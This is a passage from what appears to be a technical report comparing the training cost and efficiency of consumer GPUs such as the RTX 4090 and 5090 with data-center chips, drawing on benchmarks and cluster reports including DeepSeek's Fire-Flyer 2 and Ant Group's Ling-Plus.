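Software makes a large difference on consumer cards. Schultheis and Alistarh replaced the standard communication routines with direct memory copies, which raised the training speed of a 14-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. On four professional L40S cards, which can transfer data to each other directly, the same change raised the speed only from 9,500 to 9,900. The modified driver in the Puro-2B cluster gave a similar benefit, but Nvidia doesn't support it, and license terms prevented the researchers from publishing one of their changes.

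Older data-center chips can have slow links too. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of PCIe A100s in which data moved between servers at only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second with the standard library and 6.3 to 8.1 with custom software. A buyer of used A100s should therefore check which version is for sale, because the NVLink version has a much faster path between the chips in each server.

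### Splitting a layer across chips

Tensor parallelism is much harder to run over slow links. The chips that share a layer usually must add up their partial results twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and none of them can continue until each sum is finished.

When a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token is split over eight chips, training on one text of 4,096 tokens requires the chips to combine results 320 times. Each result takes up 67 megabytes, and each chip sends about 38 gigabytes in total. The transfers take 0.08 seconds over NVLink, and the arithmetic takes 0.54 seconds on eight H100s at 40% of peak. On eight RTX 5090s, the transfers take 1.4 seconds with the modified driver or 2.5 seconds with the standard one, and the arithmetic takes 2.6 seconds. If no communication overlaps with the arithmetic, the H100s drop from 40% to 35%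 of peak, and the RTX 5090s drop to 26% with the modified driver or 20% with the standard one.

A larger batch doesn't help, because each additional token adds more results to exchange. The transfers are also hard to overlap with computation, since the next calculation depends on them. Slow links cause the same problem for data-center chips. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split each layer of a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers of V100s, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak.

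Luo, Cui and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism altogether and combined data parallelism with pipeline parallelism. In a pipeline, a card sends the 67-megabyte result only once per group of layers, which takes about a millisecond over PCIe. The cost is idle time, because the last card has nothing to do until the first pieces of the batch reach it. With S stages and M pieces, the idle share in a simple pipeline is:

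> idle share = (S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1)

Eight pipeline stages are idle 47% of the time when the batch is split into 8 pieces, but only 10% when it is split into 64. Uneven stages add more waiting, and Luo, Gao and colleagues put total idle time at up to 30% in existing systems. Their method sends each stage to the next card in turn, which cuts idle time to below 4.5% in simulation. A good pipeline can therefore make up for slow links if the batch has enough pieces to keep every card busy.

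### Power

Consumer cards use much more electricity for the same arithmetic. The next table shows each chip's maximum power divided by its dense BF16 speed, followed by its electricity and building costs per 10^18 effective FLOP, assuming 40% MFU and 90% goodput on every chip. Electricity costs 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, as in the earlier example. The building cost is based on the figure of $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, spread over 15 years at 10% interest.

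| Chip | Watts per TFLOP/s | Electricity per 10^18 FLOP | Building per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 2.7 | 16 cents | 38 cents |
| A100 | 1.3 | 8 cents | 18 cents |
| H200 | 0.7 | 4 cents | 10 cents |

(The H100 has the same power and BF16 speed as the H200.)

Electricity and building together cost about 40 cents more per 10^18 effective FLOP for the RTX 5090 than for the H200. That is a substantial difference compared with the $1.56 for an owned H100 in the earlier example, but a low enough card price could offset it. The building costs more than the electricity. At $12 million per megawatt, room for one 575-watt card costs $6,900, several times the list price of an RTX 4090. A university with spare power and cooling in an existing machine room avoids most of the building cost.

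These figures cover only the chips. Patel and Nishball estimate that the other parts of an H100 server draw another 575 watts per chip, which would nearly double the H100's figures. Servers for consumer cards also have processors, fans and network adapters, and more of these parts are needed for the same total speed.

The power available at a site can limit computing capacity whatever the price of electricity. A megawatt can run about 1,430 H200s or 1,740 RTX 5090s, but the H200s have 3.9 times the combined speed. A laboratory that can't get more power would therefore lose most of its computing capacity by filling the site with consumer cards instead, even if they were free. Many developers face this limit, since Epoch AI reports that requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months. A cap on leading-edge chips would ease it, because developers would have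 fewer new chips to power. Some sites might then have enough spare power for less efficient hardware.

### A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

These constraints are more serious at the scale of a frontier model. Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, xAI's model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that much training in 100 days:

> chips needed = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 million seconds × peak FLOP/s × MFU × goodput)

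This comes to about 163,000 H100s at 40% MFU and 90% goodput, or about a million RTX 5090s at 30% MFU and the same goodput. The next table gives the power of the chips alone at different MFUs.

| MFU | H100 | A100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 325,000 (228 MW) | 1.03 million (412 MW) | 1.53 million (882 MW) |
| 30% | 217,000 (152 MW) | 687,000 (275 MW) | 1.02 million (588 MW) |
| 40% | 163,000 (114 MW) | 515,000 (206 MW) | 767,000 (441 MW) |

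Small clusters of consumer cards have reached higher MFUs than any in the table, but they were training small models. At the larger scale considered here, batch size limits how many chips can work at once. Unless several chips work on the same text at once, each busy chip needs its own, even in a pipeline, where each stage needs a text to work on. Developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond a certain point more text per step barely improves the update. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, or about 15,000 texts of 4,096 tokens each.

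With that batch, about 11 chips would have to share each text in a cluster of 163,000 H100s, and about 67 in a cluster of a million RTX 5090s. Chips can share a text through tensor parallelism or by dividing it into passages, but both methods require them to exchange data frequently. Eleven H100s need only slightly more than one eight-chip server, while 67 RTX 5090s would fill more than eight, with slow links both within and between them.

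The right batch size for a run this large is uncertain. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that the useful maximum grows with the square root of the amount of training text. Scaling its estimate down to this run, and keeping its assumption of 500 training tokens per active parameter, gives a batch of about 350 million tokens. The groups would then shrink to about 2 H100s or 12 RTX 5090s. The H100s would fit easily inside one server, but the consumer cards still would not. An MFU of 30% therefore looks optimistic for a million cards with today's training methods.

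### Failures in very large clusters

The calculation also assumed 90% goodput for both clusters, which is harder to achieve with more chips. In SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a 5,184-GPU cluster from a good provider fails every 4.8 hours, or once per 25,000 chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3 run had one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours. At these rates, a cluster of 163,000 H100s would fail every 9 to 19 minutes. A million RTX 5090s would fail every 1.5 to 3 minutes, assuming consumer cards are as reliable as data-center chips.

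To keep the losses to 10%, the H100 cluster would have to recover from each failure in about one to two minutes, and the RTX 5090 cluster in 9 to 18 seconds. SemiAnalysis' example implies an average loss of about 37 minutes per failure, and at that rate neither cluster would make any progress. But Patel and Nishball report that most leading laboratories copy the lost data from another chip's memory, which takes about 1.6 seconds for an H100 and loses at most one training step. Detecting the fault and bringing in a spare server take additional time. If goodput were 70%, the run would need 1.3 million RTX 5090s.

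Spare servers also add to the cost. According to SemiAnalysis, experienced providers keep 2 to 6% of their servers in reserve, which would mean roughly 3,000 to 10,000 spare chips for the H100 cluster.

Reliability also affects the choice between providers of the same chip. In SemiAnalysis' example, customers lose 13.5% of the time they pay for with a good provider and 28.4% with a weaker one. The weaker provider would have to charge about 17% less per hour to offer the same cost per effective FLOP.

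### Splitting a run across sites

A million RTX 5090s would draw about 590 megawatts. With Epoch AI's allowances for cooling, networking and storage, the site would need nearly 900 megawatts, before counting the servers' processors and fans. The largest US gas plant with spare capacity that Epoch AI found had about 800 megawatts, so the cluster would probably have to occupy more than one site.

Epoch AI's calculations suggest that splitting a training run across distant sites would slow it only slightly. Its example is a 10-gigawatt run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on Nvidia's GB200 racks at 23 sites, joined by a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber. The sites would use data parallelism, with a ring all-reduce between them. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradients come to about 1.1 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Over links of 6 petabits per second, the exchange would take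 about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel. The computation for each step takes about five seconds. Even if none of the communication overlapped with the computation, the 100-day run would last at most five days longer.

The network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million to lay the fiber. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion for the buildings, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. Epoch AI left out the signal amplifiers, which it expects to be a minor expense. It also expects developers to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because a run split across sites has more points of failure and needs permits in several places.

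A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need a much smaller network than the 10-gigawatt example. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about the model's shape, the model would have about a tenth as many parameters, and each step would take about 15 seconds. Links of roughly 160 terabits per second, about a fortieth of the capacity in that example, would keep the exchange between sites to 5% of each step or less. Burying 1,000 kilometers of fiber would cost about $53 million, compared with some $7 billion for buildings to house a million RTX 5090s. A shortage of power at any one site is therefore a weaker objection to consumer cards than the PCIe links between the cards, which fiber between sites would not speed up.

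## Benchmarks of different chips on the same training job

The calculations so far assumed an MFU for each chip. A benchmark measures it by running the same model on two kinds of hardware. Most published comparisons are between similar chips, such as a new flagship and its predecessor, or a consumer card and an A100. Most benchmark runs also last only minutes, so they measure MFU well but provide almost no information about goodput.

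### The H100 and the GB200

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, found that a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much per hour as an H100, including power and other running costs, so it has to train about 1.6 times as fast to justify its price. An H100 server links eight chips by NVLink, while a GB200 rack links 72. In August 2025 a large cloud company paid about $190,000 for an H100 server, or $250,000 ($31,000 per chip) with networking, storage and other equipment. A GB200 rack cost $3.1 million, or $3.9 million ($54,000 per chip) with the same additions. They put the H100 at $1.42 an hour without any rental margin, so the GB200 would cost about $2.27.

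The GB200 therefore has to train at least 1.6 times as fast as the H100 to break even on cost. Its BF16 peak is 2.5 times the H100's, so it needs only 63% of the H100's MFU to do this. At equal MFU, it would do about 1.58 times as much training per dollar, somewhat less than the 1.76 times implied by Epoch AI's chip prices, because the rest of the system also costs more for a GB200.

The H100 is a demanding baseline. The next table shows its MFU in benchmarks that Nvidia's engineers ran on Nvidia's own cluster.

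| Model | H100s | BF16 MFU | FP8 MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, January 2024 software | 128 | 34% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3 175B, December 2024 software | 128 | 54% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% | about 43% |

If the H100 runs at 54% MFU, the GB200 has to reach 34%. In the earlier example of an H100 rented at $3.00 an hour, an MFU of 54% in BF16 would lower the cost per 10^18 effective FLOP from $2.34 to $1.73. An MFU of 43% in FP8 would lower it to $1.09.

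The first two rows differ only in software. In twelve months, Nvidia's engineers made the same 128 chips train 57% faster in BF16 by rewriting the matrix routines and the communication library. In FP8 the gain was 34%, which cut the cost of training GPT-3 from 72 to 54.2 cents per million tokens. Electricity makes up about 5 cents of that, at the 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour used earlier. Even the January tests came a year after mass deployment of the H100 began, so a benchmark from a chip's first months can badly understate its later performance. But the gains run out. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement between November 2024 and April 2025.

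An ordinary customer may not get an MFU of 54%. Meta's Llama 3 run reached 41%, on seven times as many H100s as in the largest benchmark and with older software. MFU also depends on the provider. On one of Google Cloud's older H100 services, it was 10% below average for models of about 70 billion parameters and 15 to 20% below for a mixture-of-experts model. Since two clusters of the same chip can differ this much, a 10% difference between chips may not be due to the chips themselves.

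In August 2025 the larger doubt about the GB200 was reliability. Patel and Nishball reported that no one had yet completed a large training run on it. The copper backplane that carries NVLink between the 72 chips kept failing even after long burn-in tests, and operators had poor tools for finding the fault. But if an H100 cluster has 90% goodput and both chips have the same MFU, the GB200 needs only 57% goodput to match the H100's cost per effective FLOP. Reflection reached 77% on GB300s, which use the same rack design, so reliability no longer looks like a reason to prefer the H100.

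### MLPerf and the newest chips

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. This tests number formats better than tokens per second does, because if training in FP4 makes each step faster but requires more steps, the total time reflects both.

The November 2026 round was the first to include Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the GB300. NVIDIA (2026) compared the two chips on seven tasks, using the same number of each.

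| Task | Chips | Vera Rubin's speed relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B, pretraining | 1,024 | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4× |

The Vera Rubin chips finished the DeepSeek task in 4.14 minutes (71 chip-hours), while the GB300s took 8.03 minutes (137 chip-hours). Vera Rubin is the cheaper chip for that job if its all-in hourly cost is less than 1.94 times the GB300's. For the recommendation model, the limit is about 1.4 times. NVIDIA's comparison doesn't include prices, so it doesn't show which chip is cheaper.

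According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale in the June 2026 round. Epoch AI put its price only 10 to 20% higher, so the GB300 is clearly better value on the most favorable tasks, although it looked like worse value in BF16. The 1.6 figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how many tasks gain that much.

MLPerf results are comparable only between clusters of the same size. NVIDIA reports that its cluster of 8,192 Blackwell-generation chips trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes in June. That was four times as fast as 1,024 GB300s in November, but with eight times as many chips, so the job used 276 chip-hours instead of 137. Smaller clusters lose much less efficiency as they grow. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a scaling efficiency of about 97% from 256 to 1,024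 Vera Rubin chips.

These losses matter for slower substitute chips, because a buyer with a deadline needs more of them. Comparing equal numbers of fast and slow chips hides that cost. A fairer test uses enough slow chips for both clusters to finish at about the same time.

### Sixty-four RTX 4090s and 32 A100s

*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares training Llama 2 models on eight servers with eight RTX 4090s each and on four servers with eight A100s each. The 4090s communicated over PCIe within a server and at 100 gigabits per second between servers, while the A100s had NVLink within a server and 800 gigabits per second between servers. Each training step processed 128 texts of 4,096 tokens.

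MEPipe makes the models fit by using a new pipeline schedule. An ordinary pipeline passes whole texts from one group of layers to the next, and the first card must store the activations of several texts before it can begin a backward pass. MEPipe cuts each text into slices. In a language model, a token depends only on the tokens before it, so a card can process the first slice, pass it on and start on the second. The card then begins the backward passes earlier and can discard activations slice by slice. With four slices per text, peak activation memory falls by more than 70% without recomputation or extra communication. The cards also postpone part of the gradient calculation until they would otherwise be idle, which raises speed by another 9.4%.

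| Model | 64 RTX 4090s: time per step | RTX 4090 TFLOP/s | 32 A100s: time per step | A100 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3.17 s | 111.7 | 3.22 s | 220.4 |
| Llama 13B | 5.85 s | 116.0 | 6.13 s | 221.4 |
| Llama 34B | 17.04 s | 101.5 | 16.17 s | 213.9 |

Two RTX 4090s do about as much work as one A100. Sun and colleagues priced a server of eight RTX 4090s at $30,000 and a server of eight A100s at $150,000, as of October 2024. At those prices, the cluster of eight RTX 4090 servers cost $240,000 and the cluster of four A100 servers cost $600,000, so they reported that the RTX 4090s were 2.5 times as cost-effective. With the exact step times, the ratio is 2.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the 34-billion-parameter model.

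The paper reports 35% MFU for the RTX 4090 on the 13-billion-parameter model, which is 116 TFLOP/s divided by a peak of 330. This understates the MFU, because the training used FP32 accumulation, which halves the card's peak to 165. By the definition used here, the RTX 4090s reached 70% MFU and the A100s 71%. Both figures are about 6% too high because the FLOP count includes attention to later tokens, which a language model doesn't need. At this size, the consumer cards' PCIe connections and small memory barely slowed them. At 34 billion parameters the difference was larger, with 62% for the RTX 4090 and 69% for the A100.

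An A100 cluster running at 71% of peak has little room for improvement, which also partly addresses the suspicion that researchers tune the cheap platform and neglect the expensive one.

The RTX 4090s' 2.5-fold cost advantage counts only the purchase price of the servers. The RTX 4090s draw up to 28.8 kilowatts and the A100s 12.8. Sun and colleagues calculate that at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the A100s would take about 24 years to save enough on electricity to cover their higher price, not counting the cost of the building. With a four-year server life, no resale value, 10% interest, and the electricity and building costs from the earlier power calculations, the RTX 4090 cluster costs about $141,000 a year and the A100 cluster $218,000, which reduces the advantage to 1.55 times. A university with a spare machine room would pay for electricity but not for a new building, so its advantage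 would be 2.1 times.

### Eight RTX 4090s and eight A800s

Luo, Gao and colleagues compared rented servers, whose price includes power and space. A server with eight RTX 4090s cost $2.32 an hour, and one with eight A800s cost $8.16. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower NVLink. The researchers fully trained four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a fifth, of 235 billion, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

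The RoundPipe system avoids most traffic between cards by keeping the parameters, gradients and optimizer state in the server's main memory. Any card can run any group of layers, whereas in an ordinary pipeline each card is assigned a fixed group.

When eight cards train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, the first card loads layers 1 to 3, runs a group of texts through them piece by piece, and puts the results in the server's memory. The second card picks up each result as it arrives and runs it through layers 4 to 6, and the remaining cards continue in the same way. After the eighth card, the next layers go to the first card again. When the forward pass ends, the backward pass continues with the next card.

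A layer's backward pass takes about three times as long as its forward pass because the card first has to recompute the activations. RoundPipe therefore gives a card about three layers per turn in the forward pass but only one in the backward pass, so every turn takes about the same time. An ordinary pipeline has to use the same groups of layers for both passes, and the number of groups has to be a multiple of the number of cards. This leaves some cards idle while the slowest one finishes.

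RoundPipe sends less data over PCIe because it loads each layer onto only one card. The model's parameters take up 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. With full sharding, each card receives nearly all of that data in each pass, which takes half a second at 32 gigabytes per second. With RoundPipe, each card receives about an eighth of it, which takes a sixteenth of a second. The cards never send data directly to each other, so it doesn't matter that Nvidia's driver blocks such transfers.

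The remaining transfers can still cause delays if they happen in the wrong order. The next card can't start without the activations, but the parameters for its following turn can wait, so sending a large block of parameters first would hold up the whole pipeline. RoundPipe splits the parameters into chunks and sends them in the gaps between activations. On one RTX 4090, this raised training speed by 34% over no loading in advance and by 15% over simple loading in advance.

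Some idle time is left while the pipeline fills and empties. With N cards, M pieces of text and S turns in the forward and backward passes together:

> idle share = N × (N − 1) ÷ [M × S + N × (N − 1)]

The 32-layer model has about 43 turns, so with 16 pieces the eight cards would be idle 7.5% of the time. RoundPipe avoids most of this idle time by starting the next step before the previous one has finished. Meanwhile, the server's processor updates the parameters, one step late, and copies them to the cards layer by layer. Copying them all at once would add 2.6 to 14 seconds to each step.

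On the RTX 4090s, RoundPipe trained the four smaller models 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing software. For all five models, it reached at least 76% of the speed of existing software on the A800s. The cost ratio at that floor is:

> ($2.32 ÷ $8.16) ÷ 0.76 = 0.37

So the RTX 4090s did the same training for at most 37% of the cost.

### Equal tuning on both sides

That comparison is between new software on the consumer cards and old software on the data-center chips. Luo, Gao and colleagues also ran RoundPipe on the A800s, where it was 0.98 to 1.47 times as fast as the best existing system. The gain was largest for the bigger models, and for small ones ordinary data parallelism over NVLink was just as good.

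The test also favors the RTX 4090 by requiring every system to recompute all its activations, which a 24-gigabyte card usually has to do but an 80-gigabyte chip often doesn't. Without recomputation, an A800 could be up to a third faster.

The next table applies both corrections to the 76% floor.

| A800 software | RTX 4090 speed relative to A800 | RTX 4090 cost relative to A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing systems | 0.76 | 0.37 |
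| RoundPipe, at its largest gain | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| The same, without recomputation | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Equal tuning narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the large models for which RoundPipe helps the A800 most also need the most recomputation. The middle row looks about right. It matches the result from Sun and colleagues, whose RTX 4090s ran at 52% of the speed of well-tuned A100s, and the 53% ratio of the two chips' peak speeds. At RoundPipe's rents, a consumer card that runs at half the speed of an A800 costs a little over half as much per effective FLOP.

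Software matters more for the consumer cards than for the A800s. Before RoundPipe, the consumer cards' cost could have been as high as 81% of the A800s'. Buyers who use standard training software will probably save less than these papers report.

### Single cards

For a model that fits on one card, the links between cards make no difference. In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) trained a 206-million-parameter image generator from scratch on one RTX 4090 in about 161 hours for less than $55. They report an average "physical MFU" of 75.6%.

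Training images come in many shapes, and each new shape forces the software to recompile its code, so the researchers cropped every image to a square. At high resolution, the autoencoder, a separate fixed model that compresses each image before the main model trains on it, took about 60% of the time on a consumer card, while the main model took only 35%. For the low-resolution stage, the researchers compressed the images beforehand and kept the results in memory.

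The study's costs are based on October 2026 rents on RunPod, a GPU rental marketplace, which charged 33 cents an hour for an RTX 4090 and 40 cents for an A40, an older data-center card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The A40 is therefore better value only if it trains more than 21% faster or the job needs the extra memory.

The total cost is a poor guide to how cost-effective the hardware is. Rodrigo González and colleagues cite an earlier image generator that cost $1,890 to train on eight H100s, more than thirty times as much as theirs. But the models and training methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the hardware on cost.

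### Larger models and clusters

Much of this work is fine-tuning or timing only a few steps of training. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes the same arithmetic per token as pretraining, so its speed is a fair guide to MFU. The short runs are a more serious limitation. Sun and colleagues ran each test for 100 steps and Luo, Gao and colleagues averaged ten, so neither group measured failures. Sun and colleagues estimate that failures would waste less than 5% of the time on a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s, but they base this on the failure rate of A100s.

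Model size is a harder limit. In the 34-billion-parameter test, each RTX 4090 held 8.5 gigabytes of parameters and gradients and 6.4 gigabytes of optimizer state. After temporary data, about 5 gigabytes were left for activations, and the researchers had to cut each text into 16 slices to fit. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about twice as many pipeline stages and cards to leave the same space. Longer pipelines have more idle time, and smaller slices make the matrix multiplications less efficient. RoundPipe doesn't run out of card memory in the same way, but Luo, Gao and colleagues tested it on only one server and describe two untested ways of extending it to several.

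Sun and colleagues simulated one effect of a larger cluster, which is that each card gets less text per step. The original Llama 2 batch had 1,024 texts, so 2,048 cards would get half a text each. To match that ratio, they gave their 64 cards a batch of 32. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the best older schedule took 3.20 seconds per step, and MEPipe was 1.68 times as fast, so it took about 1.9 seconds. This is about a third of the time it took for a batch of 128, but with only a quarter of the text. The speed of each card therefore falls by 23%, and MFU falls from 70% to about 54%.

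If the A100s lost no speed in the equivalent test, the RTX 4090's cost advantage based on server prices would fall from 2.6 to 2.0 times. Including the costs of electricity and a new building, it would be about 1.2 times. The A100s would lose some speed too, but the simulation left out the additional traffic between 256 servers, which would probably slow the consumer cards more.

None of these tests ran a consumer card and an H100 on the same job, but their measured speeds allow a rough comparison. The H100 reached about 534 TFLOP/s in BF16 on GPT-3, and the RTX 4090 reached 116 TFLOP/s on the 13-billion-parameter Llama. By that measure, one H100 did the work of 4.6 RTX 4090s, although its peak speed is six times as high. But GPT-3 is thirteen times as large as that Llama model, and RTX 4090s would be slower on a model of that size, so it would take more of them to replace each H100.

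## Costs reported from real clusters and training runs

A short benchmark leaves out the network, the custom software needed for unusual hardware, and failures over weeks of training. Three Chinese groups have published their costs of training on cheaper hardware. DeepSeek reports 80% of the performance of Nvidia's standard design at half the cost, Ant Group reports a 20% saving, and researchers at Tsinghua University report 2.7 times as much computation per dollar. The three claims count different costs, and Tsinghua's advantage, the largest, disappears when both sets of hardware are costed the same way.

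### Fire-Flyer 2

In 2021, the AI company DeepSeek built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100s on PCIe cards. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* compares it with a cluster of the same size made of DGX-A100s, Nvidia's own servers, in which NVLink joins all eight chips. DeepSeek's server has one network adapter to the DGX-A100's nine, a quarter of the main memory and half as many processor cores. DeepSeek expected to manage without NVLink's faster links because many popular models at the time had fewer than a billion parameters.

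| | DeepSeek's design | DGX design |
|---|---|---|
| Measured FP16 matrix speed per chip | 220 TFLOP/s | 263 TFLOP/s |
| Average power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

(The prices are in relative units, without a currency.)

The PCIe cards had about 83% of the matrix speed of the DGX chips, and each server cost 60% as much as a DGX server. DeepSeek therefore got about 1.38 times as much matrix speed per dollar (0.83 ÷ 0.60).

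Including the network raises the ratio. The DGX design gives every chip its own connection, which takes three layers of switches for 10,000 chips. DeepSeek needed one connection per server. It also split the cluster into two zones of about 600 servers, each with a two-layer network, and let at most one job at a time run across both. The whole cluster cost 11,600 units instead of 23,000:

> 0.83 ÷ (11,600 ÷ 23,000) = 1.65

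Some of this gain comes mainly from connecting each server to the network only once, rather than from using PCIe cards. A buyer of DGX servers could have done the same, probably with little loss of speed for small models. With DeepSeek's network, the DGX cluster would have cost 19,350 units, and the ratio would have been 1.38 again.

The 83% figure also comes only from a matrix multiplication test. DeepSeek didn't train the same model on both designs, but its step times for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model allow a rough check. On 64 PCIe cards, a step of 8.4 million tokens took 64.1 seconds, or 159 TFLOP/s per card (51% MFU). Sun and colleagues' NVLink A100s reached about 209 TFLOP/s per card on a Llama model of the same size, once their overcounting of attention is corrected. That puts the PCIe cards at 76% of the NVLink speed and DeepSeek's cost advantage at a factor of about 1.5. Both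 figures are approximate because the two tests used different software and batch sizes.

Speed per chip also fell as the job grew. On 512 chips the same step took 9.7 seconds, which is 42% MFU. DeepSeek reports 91% scaling efficiency from 64 to 512 chips, but its step times imply 82%.

### The software behind the saving

DeepSeek had to write much of the cluster's software itself. Nvidia's communication library ran slowly on these servers because their AMD CPUs lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between a GPU and the network adapter. In DeepSeek's replacement, HFReduce, each of a server's eight GPUs copies its gradients to main memory, where the CPU adds them together. The servers then combine their sums over the network, and the CPU returns the result to the GPUs.

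With HFReduce, each card sends its gradients once and receives the result once, so the PCIe links carry about half as much data as in a ring all-reduce. Dedicated copying circuits on the cards handle these transfers while the rest of the chip keeps computing. HFReduce halved the training time of VGG16, an older image-recognition model, compared with the standard method in the PyTorch training framework.

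The server then became the bottleneck. Each gradient exchange moves 24 times the gradients' size through main memory, so at a practical memory speed of 320 gigabytes per second, HFReduce could exchange gradients at no more than 13.3 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek measured just over 8 gigabytes per second, partly because two of the eight cards share one port on the processor. Comparisons of chips alone don't show these limits, which can determine whether a cheap server saves money.

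Pipeline parallelism had a similar problem, because eight cards share one network adapter and would otherwise all send their results at once. DeepSeek assigned the cards in each server to different copies of the model so that they sent data at different times. The network also carried storage traffic, and DeepSeek found no setting of the standard congestion control that suited both kinds of traffic, so it turned congestion control off and tuned the routes by hand.

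### Changes for large language models

Large language models need more communication than the cluster's original design provided. DeepSeek had left room in the servers for NVLink bridges, which join cards in pairs, and later installed them to make tensor parallelism practical. The bridges also sped up gradient exchange between servers to more than 10 gigabytes per second.

However, the bridges were unreliable. In one year the cluster logged 5,521 NVLink errors, about 15 a day, or 43% of its GPU error messages. DeepSeek advises installing the bridges only where the work requires them. The company limited the damage from failures by saving each job's state every five minutes and testing every server weekly. The hardware's error correction still missed some memory errors, which engineers noticed only when a model's training error suddenly jumped.

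For its next cluster, intended for training mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek planned one network adapter per GPU, as in Nvidia's newer servers. These models' subnetworks, called experts, are on different chips, so the chips constantly exchange tokens. DeepSeek hoped to limit the extra cost by using Ethernet switches and several two-layer networks in parallel. Even if DeepSeek had paid the full price of the DGX network for Fire-Flyer 2, the total would have been 15,250 units, still a 1.25-fold advantage.

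The servers also drew 40% less power than DGX servers while training an image model, and used about 28% less energy for the same amount of work. The whole cluster drew just over 3 megawatts.

### Ling-Plus

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, trained its Ling-Plus model on five kinds of chip because it couldn't get enough of the fastest kind. Ling-Plus is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 28.8 billion of its 290 billion parameters for each token. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. It identifies the chips only by letter, in order of availability, with A the easiest to get.

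| Device | Peak TFLOP/s | Memory (GB) | Yuan per hour | FP8 | Peak TFLOP/s per hourly yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | no | 52.9 |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | no | 26.7 |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | no | 31.2 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | yes | 36.0 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | yes | 26.1 |

The specifications of Devices C, D and E match those of the A100, H100 and H20, or close variants. Device A matches no Nvidia data-center chip, and Ant trained on it with the chip manufacturer's own version of Megatron, Nvidia's training software.

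Only device A offers more peak speed per yuan than D, at 1.47 times as much. C offers 87% as much as D, and E offers 72%. Both figures are well above the scores of 0.65 for the A100 and 0.32 for the H20 based on Epoch AI's purchase prices. Older and cut-down chips therefore compare better on Ant's hourly costs, but they are still not cheaper than D per effective FLOP at equal MFU.

Training on one trillion tokens cost an estimated 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on what Zeng and colleagues call a lower-specification system. The cost on device D is enough to work out how efficiently it ran:

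> chip-hours = 6.35 million ÷ 27.5 = 231,000
>
> MFU = (6 × 28.8 × 10^9 × 10^12) ÷ (231,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12) = 21%

If the cost estimate includes time lost to failures, the 21% is MFU multiplied by goodput, and MFU alone was somewhat higher. Reflection also reported 21% for its own mixture-of-experts model on GB300s.

The researchers don't identify the lower-specification system. Device A is the most likely candidate, because they describe correcting the training software on A and compare the finished model's test scores on A and D. If it was A, the same calculation gives it an MFU of 18%. Its advantage per yuan falls from 1.47 at peak speed to 1.25 in practice, because it ran a little less efficiently than D. The other devices would have needed an MFU of 30% to 36% to produce the same saving. This is possible, because slower chips are easier to keep busy, but it seems less likely.

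The 20% saving also depends on how well Device D ran. If D's MFU had been 26%, its cost would have fallen to 5.08 million yuan, leaving no saving. Device D can also train in FP8, which would probably have lowered its cost further. A buyer with plenty of H100s and good software therefore has little reason to copy Ant. Ant's fastest chips were in heavy demand for serving customers, so being able to train the model on hardware it could get was more useful to it than the saving.

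### Moving a model between chips

Before moving training to a new kind of chip, Ant's engineers checked that basic operations and communication gave consistent results on the old and new chips. After the move, the training error still followed a different path. A tiny difference in one calculation may pass every separate test, but it builds up over many thousands of steps.

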